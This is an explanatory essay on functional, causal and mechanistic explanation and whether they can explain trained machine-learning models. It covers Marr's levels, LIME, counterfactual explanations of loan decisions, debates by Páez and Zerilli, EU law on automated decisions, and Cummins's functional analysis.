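# Functional explanation and whether it can explain trained machine-learning models

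## What functional explanation is and how it differs from causal and mechanistic explanation

A functional explanation accounts for a thing or its behaviour by citing what it does or what it is for. Philosophers and psychologists usually contrast it with mechanistic explanation, which cites the parts and processes that produce the behaviour. Many events can be explained both ways. An alarm clock beeps at seven because a circuit closes and current reaches the buzzer. It also beeps because its owner set it to wake her at seven. Both explanations are true, and they are compatible. Someone repairing the clock wants to know about the circuit, while a guest woken by the noise probably wants to know why the owner set the alarm.

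Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld use a newborn fawn as an example alongside the alarm clock in their chapter *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*. The fawn has white spots because of its genes and its environment in the womb, and also because the spots hide it from predators on sun-flecked ground.

The contrast matters in machine learning because the people who build a large language model (a system that produces text, such as ChatGPT or Claude) know what they trained it to do but know much less about how it does it. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) start from this asymmetry in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, noting that the builders wrote down the training objective, even though much about the system is hard to interpret. Functional explanations are therefore often available when mechanistic ones are not, but whether they explain much is a separate question.

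### Three kinds of explanation that overlap

A causal explanation cites what an outcome depends on, so that changing the cited factor would change the outcome. If you cut the wire to an alarm clock's buzzer, the clock stays silent, and if you move the alarm setting to eight, it beeps at eight, so the wire and the setting are both causes in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists this view of causation among four in use, all of which have problems. Critics of the dependence view say it is hard to state exactly what makes a claim about "what would have happened" true. A rival view, on which a cause must transmit some physical quantity such as momentum, has difficulty with omissions, as when a plant dies because nobody watered it. The dependence view fits functional explanation better, since someone who cites a purpose is seldom describing a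 physical transfer.

A mechanistic explanation is a causal explanation that also describes a system's parts, what each part does, and how their arrangement makes them jointly responsible for the behaviour. The arrangement matters because an alarm clock's battery, switch and buzzer can't sound the alarm unless they are connected. Many causal explanations don't include this detail. For example, "The alarm went off because she turned the wrong dial" names a cause but doesn't describe how the clock works.

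A functional explanation can also be causal, and it can be part of a mechanistic explanation. If the clock's owner had not wanted to wake at seven, the clock would not have beeped at seven, so the beep depends on her purpose. A repairer who explains that the buzzer turns current into sound is describing part of the mechanism by saying what it does. In 2005 Bechtel and Abrahamsen defined a mechanism as a structure performing a function, but the minimal definition that many philosophers now use drops that requirement to include mechanisms that serve no purpose. The distinction that matters for trained models is between explanations that describe the parts and explanations that leave them out.

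### What "function" can mean

Much confusion comes from the word "function" itself, which has at least four senses in this literature.

| Sense | What it picks out | In an alarm clock | In a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical function | A mapping that assigns an output to each input | From time and setting to sound or silence | From the text so far to a probability for each possible next word |
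| Role function | What a part contributes to a capacity of the whole system | The buzzer turns current into sound | Some internal component keeps track of whether a quotation is still open |
| Selected function | The past effect that explains why a trait persisted | Loud buzzers woke earlier buyers, so makers went on fitting them | Closing quotations improved predictions during training, so training kept the weights that do it |
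| Deployment function | What people design, deploy or use the thing to do | Waking its owner | Answering a bank's customers |

The philosopher Robert Cummins gave the best-known account of role functions, and Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan gave the best-known accounts of selected functions. A thing can easily have a function in one sense but not in another. A clock used as a doorstop has a deployment function that its maker did not intend. Similarly, a bank can use a language model for a task that never came up in the model's training.

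The mathematical sense of "function" differs from the others because every device, even a broken one, has a function in that sense. A clock with a dead battery maps every time of day to silence. Stating the mapping that a model computes describes its behaviour, perhaps very precisely, but doesn't explain why the model behaves that way.

Writers on machine learning often switch between senses of "function" without saying so. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "functional explanations" for accounts of how a network's internal components transform inputs into outputs, which this report calls mechanistic explanations. Engineers use "function" in its mathematical sense when they call the score that training lowers a "loss function". Ku and colleagues also mean that score when they write of the function a language model performs, but there the word also suggests purpose.

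### How an effect can seem to explain its cause

An old puzzle about functional explanations is that they seem to explain an earlier event by a later one. If we say that an alarm clock beeps to wake its owner, we explain the beep by her waking, which happens after it. If she is already awake, the effect we cite never happens.

The leading accounts explain purposeful action by citing an earlier state of mind. For example, an alarm clock's owner wanted to wake at seven and believed that the alarm would do it. If nobody intended the effect, these accounts follow Wright in citing earlier instances of the same effect. Spots hid past fawns, for example, and this helped spots persist and spread down to the present fawn.

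People who haven't read the philosophers seem to apply something like this test. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe a 2006 experiment in which Lombrozo and Susan Carey gave adults short stories followed by why-questions and candidate answers. Participants accepted a functional explanation of a property only if they also agreed, roughly, that the thing probably wouldn't have had the property if the property didn't have the effect cited in the explanation.

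People can agree to a causal claim without checking it, though. In later work by Emily Liquin and Lombrozo, participants judged functional explanations largely by how well the feature seemed to suit the function, and information about function made them less sensitive to details about the feature's origin. Adults under time pressure will accept that water condenses in order to moisten the air. A good fit between a feature and a purpose is therefore weak evidence that the purpose explains the feature. Someone who says a language model has a trait because of what the trait achieves is making a claim about the model's history that may or may not be true.

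### How training produces a model

That history consists mostly of training. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output. Its *weights* are the numbers the calculation uses on every run, and a large model has billions of them. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. A network that labels photographs uses the same weights for a cat as for a bus but produces different activations. This report uses "internal workings" to mean a model's weights, its activations and the steps it computes with them, but not the chips that carry out the arithmetic.

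Engineers choose a *training objective*, a quantity that measures how well the network is doing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve it. For large language models, the main objective is next-token prediction, where a token is a word or part of a word. The usual loss for a single token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and zero when *p* is 1. The training objective is the average of this loss over a huge body of text. Later stages of training often adjust the weights to raise a reward instead, such as one based on people's ratings of whole answers.

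The standard procedure is *gradient descent*. If *L*(*w*) is the average loss when the weights are *w*, the gradient, ∇*L*(*w*), gives for each weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. One step replaces *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. This slightly lowers each weight whose increase would raise the loss, and slightly raises each weight whose increase would lower it. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and training repeats the step a very large number of times. The direction of each change depends on its effect on the loss, not on whether a programmer would have chosen the resulting method of calculation.

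The loss is also measured only on the training examples. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A network that learned to recognise cows from photographs of cows in fields may rely on the grass, which lowers the training loss but can make the network fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

Any trained model can then be explained mechanistically in two ways. Philosophers of science distinguish *constitutive* explanations, of how a thing works, from *etiological* ones, of how it came to be. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021), in *What is a 'mechanism'?*, give the examples of a clock, which ticks because a motor turns a gear, and the Grand Canyon, which exists because a river wore away the rock. They asked two groups of a hundred adults each to choose between the two kinds for the same phenomenon, such as an owl's twisting neck. Both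 groups tended to prefer the constitutive kind, both when picking a question and when picking an answer.

Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of trained neural networks, has likewise mostly described which mechanisms a network ended up with. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) identifies how and why those mechanisms form as a question with much room for further work. A functional explanation that appeals to training is a kind of etiological explanation. It identifies the effect that training favoured but leaves out the individual steps.

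### Marr's levels and the two meanings of "implementation"

The best-known argument for explaining an information-processing system without starting from its parts comes from the vision scientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) recalls that in the 1960s he had expected the study of single nerve cells to explain the brain. He came to doubt this. Finding a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, he wrote, would show that the cell exists, but not why the brain has it or how to build one out of the simpler cells already known. He concluded that an account of the brain's task was missing.

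Marr therefore proposed three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level, *computational*, covers what the device computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, reordering the goods or splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. The middle level, *representation and algorithm*, covers how the device does it, such as by writing prices in decimal numerals, adding the rightmost digits and carrying. The bottom level is *hardware implementation*, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's wires and transistors, and Marr mentions a machine made of wooden Tinkertoy parts that plays noughts and crosses by a standard algorithm.

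The shoppers' rules do not quite define addition, though Marr calls it a theorem that they do. A register that cubed two prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would also satisfy every rule, and it would charge about $4.50 for a $3 item and a $4 item together. Singling out addition requires a further premise, such as that adding a one-cent item always raises the bill by one cent. The slip does not damage Marr's general point, but it shows that in this style of explanation, a description of the task can seem to settle what is computed when it leaves several possibilities open.

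Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so some phenomena can be explained at just one or two of them. Afterimages, such as the one left by a bright bulb, are mainly a matter of the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Explaining the flip requires some network of cells with two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that didn't also mention that the drawing has two reasonable three-dimensional interpretations. Marr still held that complete understanding requires all three levels.

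Defining a functional explanation as one that makes no reference to implementation, in Marr's sense, is ambiguous for neural networks because writers disagree about what belongs at the implementation level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, stays close to Marr and uses the level to distinguish an algorithm run as Python on a MacBook from the same algorithm run as C++ on a PC or by a person sorting index cards. Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons, their weights and the circuits they form at this level, by analogy with neurons in a brain. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) likewise places the algorithm's neural substrate there. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) allow the medium to be physical or software. They also discuss earlier work that applied Marr's levels to the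 learning process, where "algorithm" meant the training procedure and "implementation" meant software choices such as the network's architecture.

Part of the trouble is that Marr's book dropped a level from his earlier scheme. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, points out that Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio had four levels in 1976, including one for "mechanisms" between the algorithm and the hardware. In an ordinary computer, the processor and memory belong at the mechanisms level, and the microchips that realise them belong at the hardware level. Neural networks strain the scheme further because, as Ku and colleagues concede, they blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

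If "implementation" means hardware, it is easy to explain a model without describing its implementation, as it is for any software. The same weights give the same outputs on another manufacturer's chips, apart from small rounding differences. Similarly, we can explain why a spreadsheet gives the wrong total without knowing about transistors.

The dispute is over leaving out the learned algorithm. A programmer chose the cash register's algorithm and can look it up, so leaving it out is a convenience. For a trained network, engineers wrote the training procedure, but researchers have to discover what the finished weights compute. Davies and Khakzar note the trivial answer that the algorithm is the whole calculation from input to output, multiplication by multiplication. This is correct but doesn't explain what the network is doing.

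Researchers disagree about how much can be explained while the algorithm remains unknown. Ku and colleagues think that knowing what problem a model solves can give significant insight into its behaviour even when the lower levels stay opaque. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) similarly allows that a theory of the human mind in terms of symbols and rules might be useful at the computational level even if nothing like it happens at the lower levels. By contrast, advocates of neural-network models of cognition, whom Ku and colleagues cite, argued in 2010 that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation at all.

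*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that many possible algorithms can perform a given task, so a model's success at the task does not reveal which one it uses. Studying behaviour can still help, the paper argues, because edge cases and patterns of breakdown can rule algorithms out, and it regards the supposed choice between behavioural and mechanistic research as misleading at best. But such evidence is useful because it narrows down the mechanism, so it gives less support to the hope of explaining a model without its mechanism.

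### Whether functional understanding is a different kind of understanding

If functional and mechanistic explanations can both be true of one event, someone who grasps both understands more than someone who grasps only one. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld ask whether this person has two kinds of understanding or one kind with two objects. Their *weak differentiation thesis* is that mechanistic and functional understanding have importantly different objects. The *strong differentiation thesis* adds that they also involve different relations between the mind and the world. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld endorse the weak thesis and argue only tentatively for the strong one.

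The evidence for the weak thesis comes largely from experiments on how people reason. In one, Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne told participants about an invented plant, the narp. A gene called XP2 causes its speckled pattern, and the pattern attracts butterflies, which help with pollination. Participants explained in a sentence why narps are speckled, and could mention the gene, the butterflies or both. They then learned that the narp's speckles were high in contrast, and judged whether this would also be true of another plant with the gene or another plant that attracts butterflies. Those who had given a functional explanation were more willing than the rest to extend the property to the plant with the same function. For living things, they were also less willing to extend it to the plant with the same cause. Since participants chose their own explanations, the result may partly reflect existing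 habits of thought, but it suggests that functional and causal explanations lead people to generalize what they know to different cases.

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld add that each kind of understanding helps with different predictions, and that functional explanations may feel more immediately satisfying, though they admit this last claim goes beyond the data. They argue that none of this establishes the strong thesis. Knowledge of statistics supports inductive inference and knowledge of geometry supports deductive inference, yet both are knowledge. Likewise, knowing that one is in danger feels different from knowing that one is safe, but both are still knowledge. They also resist the opposite conclusion, that functions and mechanisms are merely two of countless things a person might attend to. Goals and proximate causes often pick out dependence relations that hold when background conditions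 vary, which makes them unusually good guides to prediction and intervention.

They offer two arguments for the strong thesis. The first is that functional understanding includes a standard of success. Anyone who learns that an alarm clock is for waking its owner can judge whether it did so well, whereas a closed circuit considered only as a cause is neither good nor bad. The standard also depends on a point of view, since camouflage is good for the fawn but bad for the mountain lion. So functional understanding seems to involve something like a desire about how the world should go, as well as beliefs about how it is.

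The other argument is that functional understanding requires only a possible account of how something came about, while mechanistic understanding requires the actual one. For example, someone can be satisfied that the clock beeped because its designers made it to wake people, without ever learning whether it works by electricity or compressed air.

The argument from standards seems the better of the two, because tolerance of missing detail looks like a difference in what a person understands, and by Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's own reasoning, that does not make it a different kind of understanding. Tolerating missing detail still has a practical drawback. People tend to overrate how well they understand devices such as helicopters and flush toilets, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. One suggested reason is that they mistake knowing what a device is for, or how it behaves,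 for knowing what goes on inside it. In a 2010 experiment, participants whom the researchers had put into a more abstract frame of mind, which goes with thinking about functions, showed the illusion more strongly.

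## Explaining single decisions without opening the model

When a bank's model refuses a loan, the applicant usually wants to know why it refused that loan, not how the model works in general. Anyone who can run the model can investigate this without looking at its weights, by changing something in the application and seeing whether the decision changes. Two well-known methods do this systematically. One fits a simple model to the results of many such trials, and the other searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

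### Fitting a simple model near one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method doesn't look inside the model, so it works on any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as loans to grant and loans to refuse). The hope is that a complicated model behaves simply in a small region around one input, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight.

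LIME breaks the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph. It makes thousands of altered copies with some of the pieces missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results. If *f* is the original model, *x* is the input, and *G* is a family of simple models such as weighted sums, LIME looks for the *g* in *G* that minimises

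*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

The first term measures how badly *g* mimics *f* near *x*. Ribeiro and colleagues summed π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² over all the altered copies. Here *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ lists which pieces it still has, and π(*z*) is a weight that shrinks as *z* becomes less like *x*. The second term, Ω(*g*), penalises complexity. For text, they ruled out any explanation with more than *K* words. A larger *K* allows a closer fit but gives the reader more to take in.

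Suppose a model gives an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 a refusal probability of 0.80, and the bank refuses anyone at 0.50 or above. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only two changes are possible, raising the income to £50,000 and clearing the debt, and that each change halves the weight.

| Income | Debt | Model's refusal probability | Weight | Simple model's estimate |
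|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | £10,000 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.78 |
| £50,000 | £10,000 | 0.24 | 1/2 | 0.28 |
| £30,000 | None | 0.44 | 1/2 | 0.48 |
| £50,000 | None | 0.06 | 1/4 | −0.02 |

The best-fitting weighted sum starts at −0.02, adds 0.50 for the low income and adds 0.30 for the debt, so the income counted for more than the debt. The estimate for the actual application is off by only 0.02, but the estimate for the least similar one is an impossible negative probability. If *K* were 1, the best explanation would mention only income. The weighted error would rise from 0.0036 to 0.0486, and the applicant wouldn't learn that clearing her debt would also have got her the loan.

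To check whether LIME picks out the right features, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is encouraging, but LIME can't be checked this way on a large network, because nobody has a list of the features the network uses. LIME also can't explain some behaviour. For example, no list of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour belongs to the whole picture.

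### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the input values that led to a model's result and other values that would have led to a different result if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change in values is as small as possible. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have got it with an income of £45,000.

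To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and search over inputs. If *x* is the actual application, *x*′ an altered one and *y*′ the desired result, they minimise

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalises missing the desired result, and the second penalises moving far from the actual application. They raise λ until the result is close enough to *y*′. The distance *d* adds up |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ over the features, where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median gap between people's values for feature *k* and the median value. A £1,000 change in income therefore counts for little if incomes vary a lot. Adding absolute rather than squared differences tends to produce answers that change only a few features, which are easier to explain.

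In the loan example, suppose the refusal probability drops below 0.50 if either income rises to £45,000 or debt falls to £2,000. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, the change in income has a distance of 15,000/10,000 = 1.5 and the change in debt has a distance of 8,000/4,000 = 2. The bank would therefore cite income. If the MAD for debt were £8,000, the distance for debt would be 1 and the bank would cite debt instead, even though neither the model nor the applicant had changed. Wachter and colleagues accept that the closest counterfactual may not be the most helpful and suggest offering several.

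They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, undergraduate grade average and entrance-exam score, then asked what would have to change for each student's predicted grade to be average. The answers depended heavily on how they measured distance. With an unscaled squared distance, and with race limited to the two values in the data, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the same student needed 2.9 and a much better exam score.

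The counterfactuals for black students included changing their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this does not show race was irrelevant to those predictions, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the factors a decision depends on.

For images, the same kind of search often finds *adversarial perturbations*, which are changes too slight for a person to notice but which alter the model's answer. A statement about such a change may be true of the model, but it doesn't help anyone understand the classification.

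### What a decision depends on and what a model is for

These methods are functional only in the mathematical sense of "function". They describe part of the mapping from inputs to outputs, so the applicant can learn from them what her refusal depended on, but not what the model is for. If the bank used the same model to choose which customers should get a leaflet on debt advice, every number in the loan example would stay the same.

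The two ideas are easy to confuse. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez takes his account of functional understanding from Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, but when he applies it to trained models, he has it cover the relation between a model's features and its decisions as well as the model's purpose. He describes LIME as a way of giving functional explanations, even though LIME's explanations don't refer to a purpose.

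In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) classes LIME as a "diagnostic" explanation and reserves "role explanation" for an account that justifies using a model by placing it in its social setting. Role explanation in this sense is close to deployment function and has little to do with role functions in Cummins's sense. Yao compares diagnostics to an aircraft's flight recorder, which gives crash investigators their first clues, although they also have to look at crews, maintenance and regulations. The label "diagnostic" may overstate what LIME does, since Yao applies it to explanations that identify mechanisms inside a model, and LIME identifies only which inputs mattered.

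### Whether the dependence is causal

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that explanations of this kind are not strictly causal. On his view, a trained model is software, and more specifically a mathematical object that approximates a function, rather than a physical object. Many different computers can run it, but the model itself is abstract and has no causes or effects, although the computers do. So on this view, an input relates to its output more as 7 and 5 relate to their sum than as a spark relates to a fire.

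Buijsman doesn't conclude that the explanations are empty, because the output still depends on the input, in the sense that a different input could have given a different output. He also goes through the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for an intervention, which is roughly a change to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. Changing a model's input meets all of these conditions if we drop the word "cause" from them.

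The harder problem is to say why the applicant's income explains the refusal, rather than the refusal explaining the income. Causes explain their effects and not the reverse, but mathematical calculations can often be done in either direction. If a mother shares 23 strawberries equally among three children, we can work out that each gets seven with two left over, or work back from the sevens and the two to the 23. The search for a counterfactual likewise starts from a desired output and works back to an input. Some philosophers reply that a change in output doesn't settle which input would have changed. Buijsman answers that it does once someone has fixed a distance measure. His own solution is that any computer running the model must have the input before it can calculate the output.

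This solution takes its direction of explanation from the causal order of events in real computers, which suggests that the dispute is partly about what needs explaining. It is a mathematical fact that the model assigns 0.80 to an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000. But the applicant asked why a particular bank refused her, which is an event that depended on what she had typed into a form. If a cause is something an outcome depends on, the explanation of that event is causal. Buijsman's reading works better for explanations that don't concern any particular run of the model. For example, a theorem shows that, outside special cases, no risk score can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. This explains why engineers keep meeting the same trade-off, without referring to any physical process.

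In either case, the dependence holds in the model but may not hold in the world. Wachter and colleagues point out that one can state a counterfactual about a model without knowing whether its inputs have any causal connection to what it predicts. The applicant's refusal may depend on her income even if a higher income would not make her more likely to repay. Raising her income in real life could also change other entries on the form, such as how long she has been in her job.

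### Whether such explanations give up on the question

Páez thinks that aiming for functional understanding means giving up, to some extent, on explaining why a model does what it does. He compares it to trusting an oracle. His argument has three parts of unequal strength.

Páez begins with distribution shift. A model can be accurate on past data because of a pattern that will not last, so he concludes that we need some grasp of how the model works before we can trust it. The premise is correct, and Ribeiro and colleagues give a good example. They trained a classifier to tell messages posted to a Christian newsgroup from those posted to an atheist one. It scored 94.0% on held-out messages from the same collection, but 57.3% on a new set of web pages about the two subjects. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading features, scored 88.6% on the original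 test and 69.0% on the web pages.

But LIME exposed the fault without anyone opening the model. Its explanations showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheist class. Ribeiro and colleagues then showed explanations from both versions to people with no expertise in machine learning. Most could tell which version would do better in the real world, even though it had the lower test score.

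In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing the explanations, so a little of the change may have come from being asked again, but the jump in mentions of snow is hard to explain that way.

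These results count against Páez's conclusion that only knowledge of how a model works can protect us from distribution shift. But he still seems right on a narrower point. LIME revealed these faults because people already knew that snow is not part of a wolf, and because the bad feature was present in the examples they looked at. If a model behaves badly only on inputs nobody has tried, LIME's explanations of ordinary inputs may look fine. Two models can also agree on every input tested and still work differently inside.

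Páez makes the related claim that tinkering, or changing inputs and watching the outputs, gives only weak generalisations, while true counterfactual reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works. This seems too strong. Running the bank's model on an income of £45,000 settles what it would have done with that income, and no theory could do better. The generalisations are weak when someone extends them to inputs that nobody has run.

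Páez's second complaint, that methods designed to suit users tend to oversimplify, has more force against LIME and counterfactuals as people use them in practice. An explanation limited to one feature can leave out the debt in the loan example, and a counterfactual can leave out race when race mattered. But the complaint also applies to the remedy Páez prefers, which is to build simpler stand-ins for the whole model, such as linear approximations or decision trees. He admits that these can mislead unless users know where they stop being accurate. LIME also builds a linear stand-in, but for a smaller region, and its users can measure how well it fits there.

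Finally, Páez argues that knowing how accurate a model has been is not enough to settle who is to blame for a harmful decision. That is true, but input-output methods provide more than a record of accuracy. A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, whatever the network was doing inside. It does not prove illegal discrimination, since the law sometimes permits such a dependence. It also does not show whether the fault came from the training data, a programming error or the bank's choice of model, which a court or an engineer often needs to know. Wachter and colleagues themselves think that statistics over many decisions are better for finding systematic bias than explanations of single cases.

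### Zerilli's defence of incomplete explanations

Unlike Páez, Zerilli asks in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* whether an explanation lets someone judge if a decision was justified. He argues that a brief explanation that predicts what the model will do is often enough for this. It need not be complete, or even faithful to the model's calculations. He mostly phrases such explanations in terms of what a model "believes", but accepts other wording that is as brief and predictive.

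Zerilli argues partly by comparing models with people. If a council bans tall buildings, residents judge the ban by the council's stated reasons, without asking to scan the councillors' brains. Since these models are taking over people's jobs, he sees no reason to hold them to a stricter standard by default. He also points out that a short explanation can be enough to support a complaint. If a prisoner learns that his risk score went up because he is Hispanic and has a sibling with a conviction for union picketing, he can challenge the score without knowing anything about the network's layers.

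The wolf classifier suits this argument well, because "there was snow" is enough to show that the classification was unjustified. Another of Zerilli's examples is weaker. He writes that a risk-assessment tool with 137 variables turned out to be predictable from just two, the offender's age and number of previous convictions. The 2018 study he cites, by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, found that a classifier using those two variables predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool. Two forecasters can be right equally often while disagreeing about many individual people, so similar accuracy doesn't show that the two variables predict the tool's scores.

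Zerilli also seems too tolerant of unfaithful explanations in one case he discusses. Suppose a model uses criminal history and age, which are both correlated with race, but does not use race itself. He accepts that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. It might well help someone studying the model's effects on different groups. But it would be a poor answer to a prisoner who asked why he got his score, because changing the race on his record would not change the score. That answer has to cite something the score depended on, not just something correlated with it.

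Zerilli accepts that some cases need deeper explanations. Engineers repairing a malfunction have to look inside the model. Sometimes the reason for a decision is clear but puzzling, as when a medical model associated asthma with better recovery from pneumonia. The likely cause was that hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. An account of the network's internal workings might not have revealed this either, because the missing fact was about hospitals.

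### What European law requires

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union read the regulation more generously in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian court hearing the dispute asked the Court of Justice what that phrase meant.

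The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

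The judgment gives some support to Zerilli, since it requires an explanation that a person can use rather than a complete one. But the words "actually applied" fit badly with his tolerance for explanations that merely predict. A counterfactual found by running the credit model itself seems more likely to meet that wording than a loose approximation. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

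### How people use explanations that cite a purpose

Neither LIME nor a counterfactual supplies a purpose, and there is evidence that purposes affect what people infer and which explanations they like. The narp experiment linked functional explanations to generalising by shared function, but its participants had chosen their own explanations. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014) dealt with this in a second experiment by supplying functional or mechanistic explanations, or by using sample explanations to prompt participants to produce one kind or the other. All participants had the same information about causes and functions. Functional explanations were again linked to generalising by shared function, while the corresponding link for mechanistic explanations was weaker.

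This study doesn't support Páez's inference that a functional understanding of a model will make it easier for users to conclude that similar inputs lead to similar decisions. The participants generalised between things with the same purpose, such as attracting butterflies, not between similar inputs. The finding applies more directly to someone who learns that a hospital's chatbot gives cautious answers because the hospital uses it to advise patients. That person may expect the same caution from another hospital's chatbot, even though a different company may have trained it differently.

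In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to explain what a self-driving vehicle did in 14 driving scenarios, and then asked 382 people to rate the explanations. Raters judged explanations that cited a purpose to be significantly better than counterfactual ones. The best predictor of how good they thought an explanation was, was the degree to which it seemed to cite a purpose.

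This is some evidence against the view that counterfactuals are the natural way to explain automated decisions to the public, but it may not apply to loans. Someone watching a car change lanes probably wants to know what it will do next, whereas someone refused a loan may want to know what she could change. The ratings also measure how good an explanation seems, not whether it is true. People may rate "It slowed down to let the cyclist pass" highly even if the vehicle braked because its software misclassified a shadow as a wall.

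## Explaining a capacity by the simpler capacities that make it up

LIME and counterfactual explanations show what one decision depended on, but not how a model can make such decisions. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people, because for most of the field's history they could observe behaviour but not the brain processes behind it. They usually solve it with *functional analysis*, which explains a complex capacity by an organised set of simpler ones.

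### How functional analysis works

Cummins set out this method in *Functional Analysis* (1975). He began with a kind of explanation that doesn't need it. Some objects rise when released under water because the water pushes them up with a force equal to the weight of the water they displace, which is greater than their own weight. This explains the tendency to rise as an instance of general laws, without dividing it into anything simpler.

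General laws are little help if we want to know how someone multiplies 24 by 13 on paper. A functional analysis would go roughly like this:

1. Choose the capacity to explain, which here is multiplying two-digit numbers.
2. Divide it into simpler capacities, such as recalling the product of two digits, carrying, shifting a row one place to the left, and adding columns.
3. Show how the simpler capacities yield the whole when someone exercises them in the right order. She multiplies 24 by 3 to get 72, multiplies 24 by 1 and shifts the result to get 240, and adds the two rows to get 312.

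If one of the simpler capacities is still puzzling, it can be broken down in the same way. Cummins thought the process should ideally continue until general laws can explain the capacities that remain. He compared this kind of explanation to explaining how an assembly line makes a product by listing what each worker or machine can do and the order in which they do it. He also mentioned circuit diagrams, in which each symbol stands for any object with a certain electrical capacity, whatever its material.

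This leads to a more exact definition of role function. Suppose *x* is part of a system *s*, and we have an analysis of how *s* can do ψ. Relative to that analysis, the function of *x* is to do φ if *x* can do φ in *s* and the analysis adequately explains the capacity of *s* to do ψ partly by citing the capacity of *x* to do φ. For example, the heart's function is to pump, relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen. A function in this sense needn't help the organism survive. If flying became useless to pigeons, their wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly.

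Almost every part of every system contributes to something, so Cummins needed a way to tell useful analyses from empty ones. His test case was the noise the circulatory system makes. Each part makes its own sound, the heart supplies the throb, and together they produce the noise. This analysis is true but explains very little. On Cummins's criteria, an analysis explains more if the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the one they explain, if they differ in kind from it, and if they must be organised in a complex way to produce it. He accepted that these are matters of degree.

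The criteria rule out some tempting explanations of language models, such as the explanation that a model can answer questions about French history because it can answer questions about French kings and French wars. These smaller capacities are hardly less sophisticated than the large one, they are the same in kind, and no organisation connects them.

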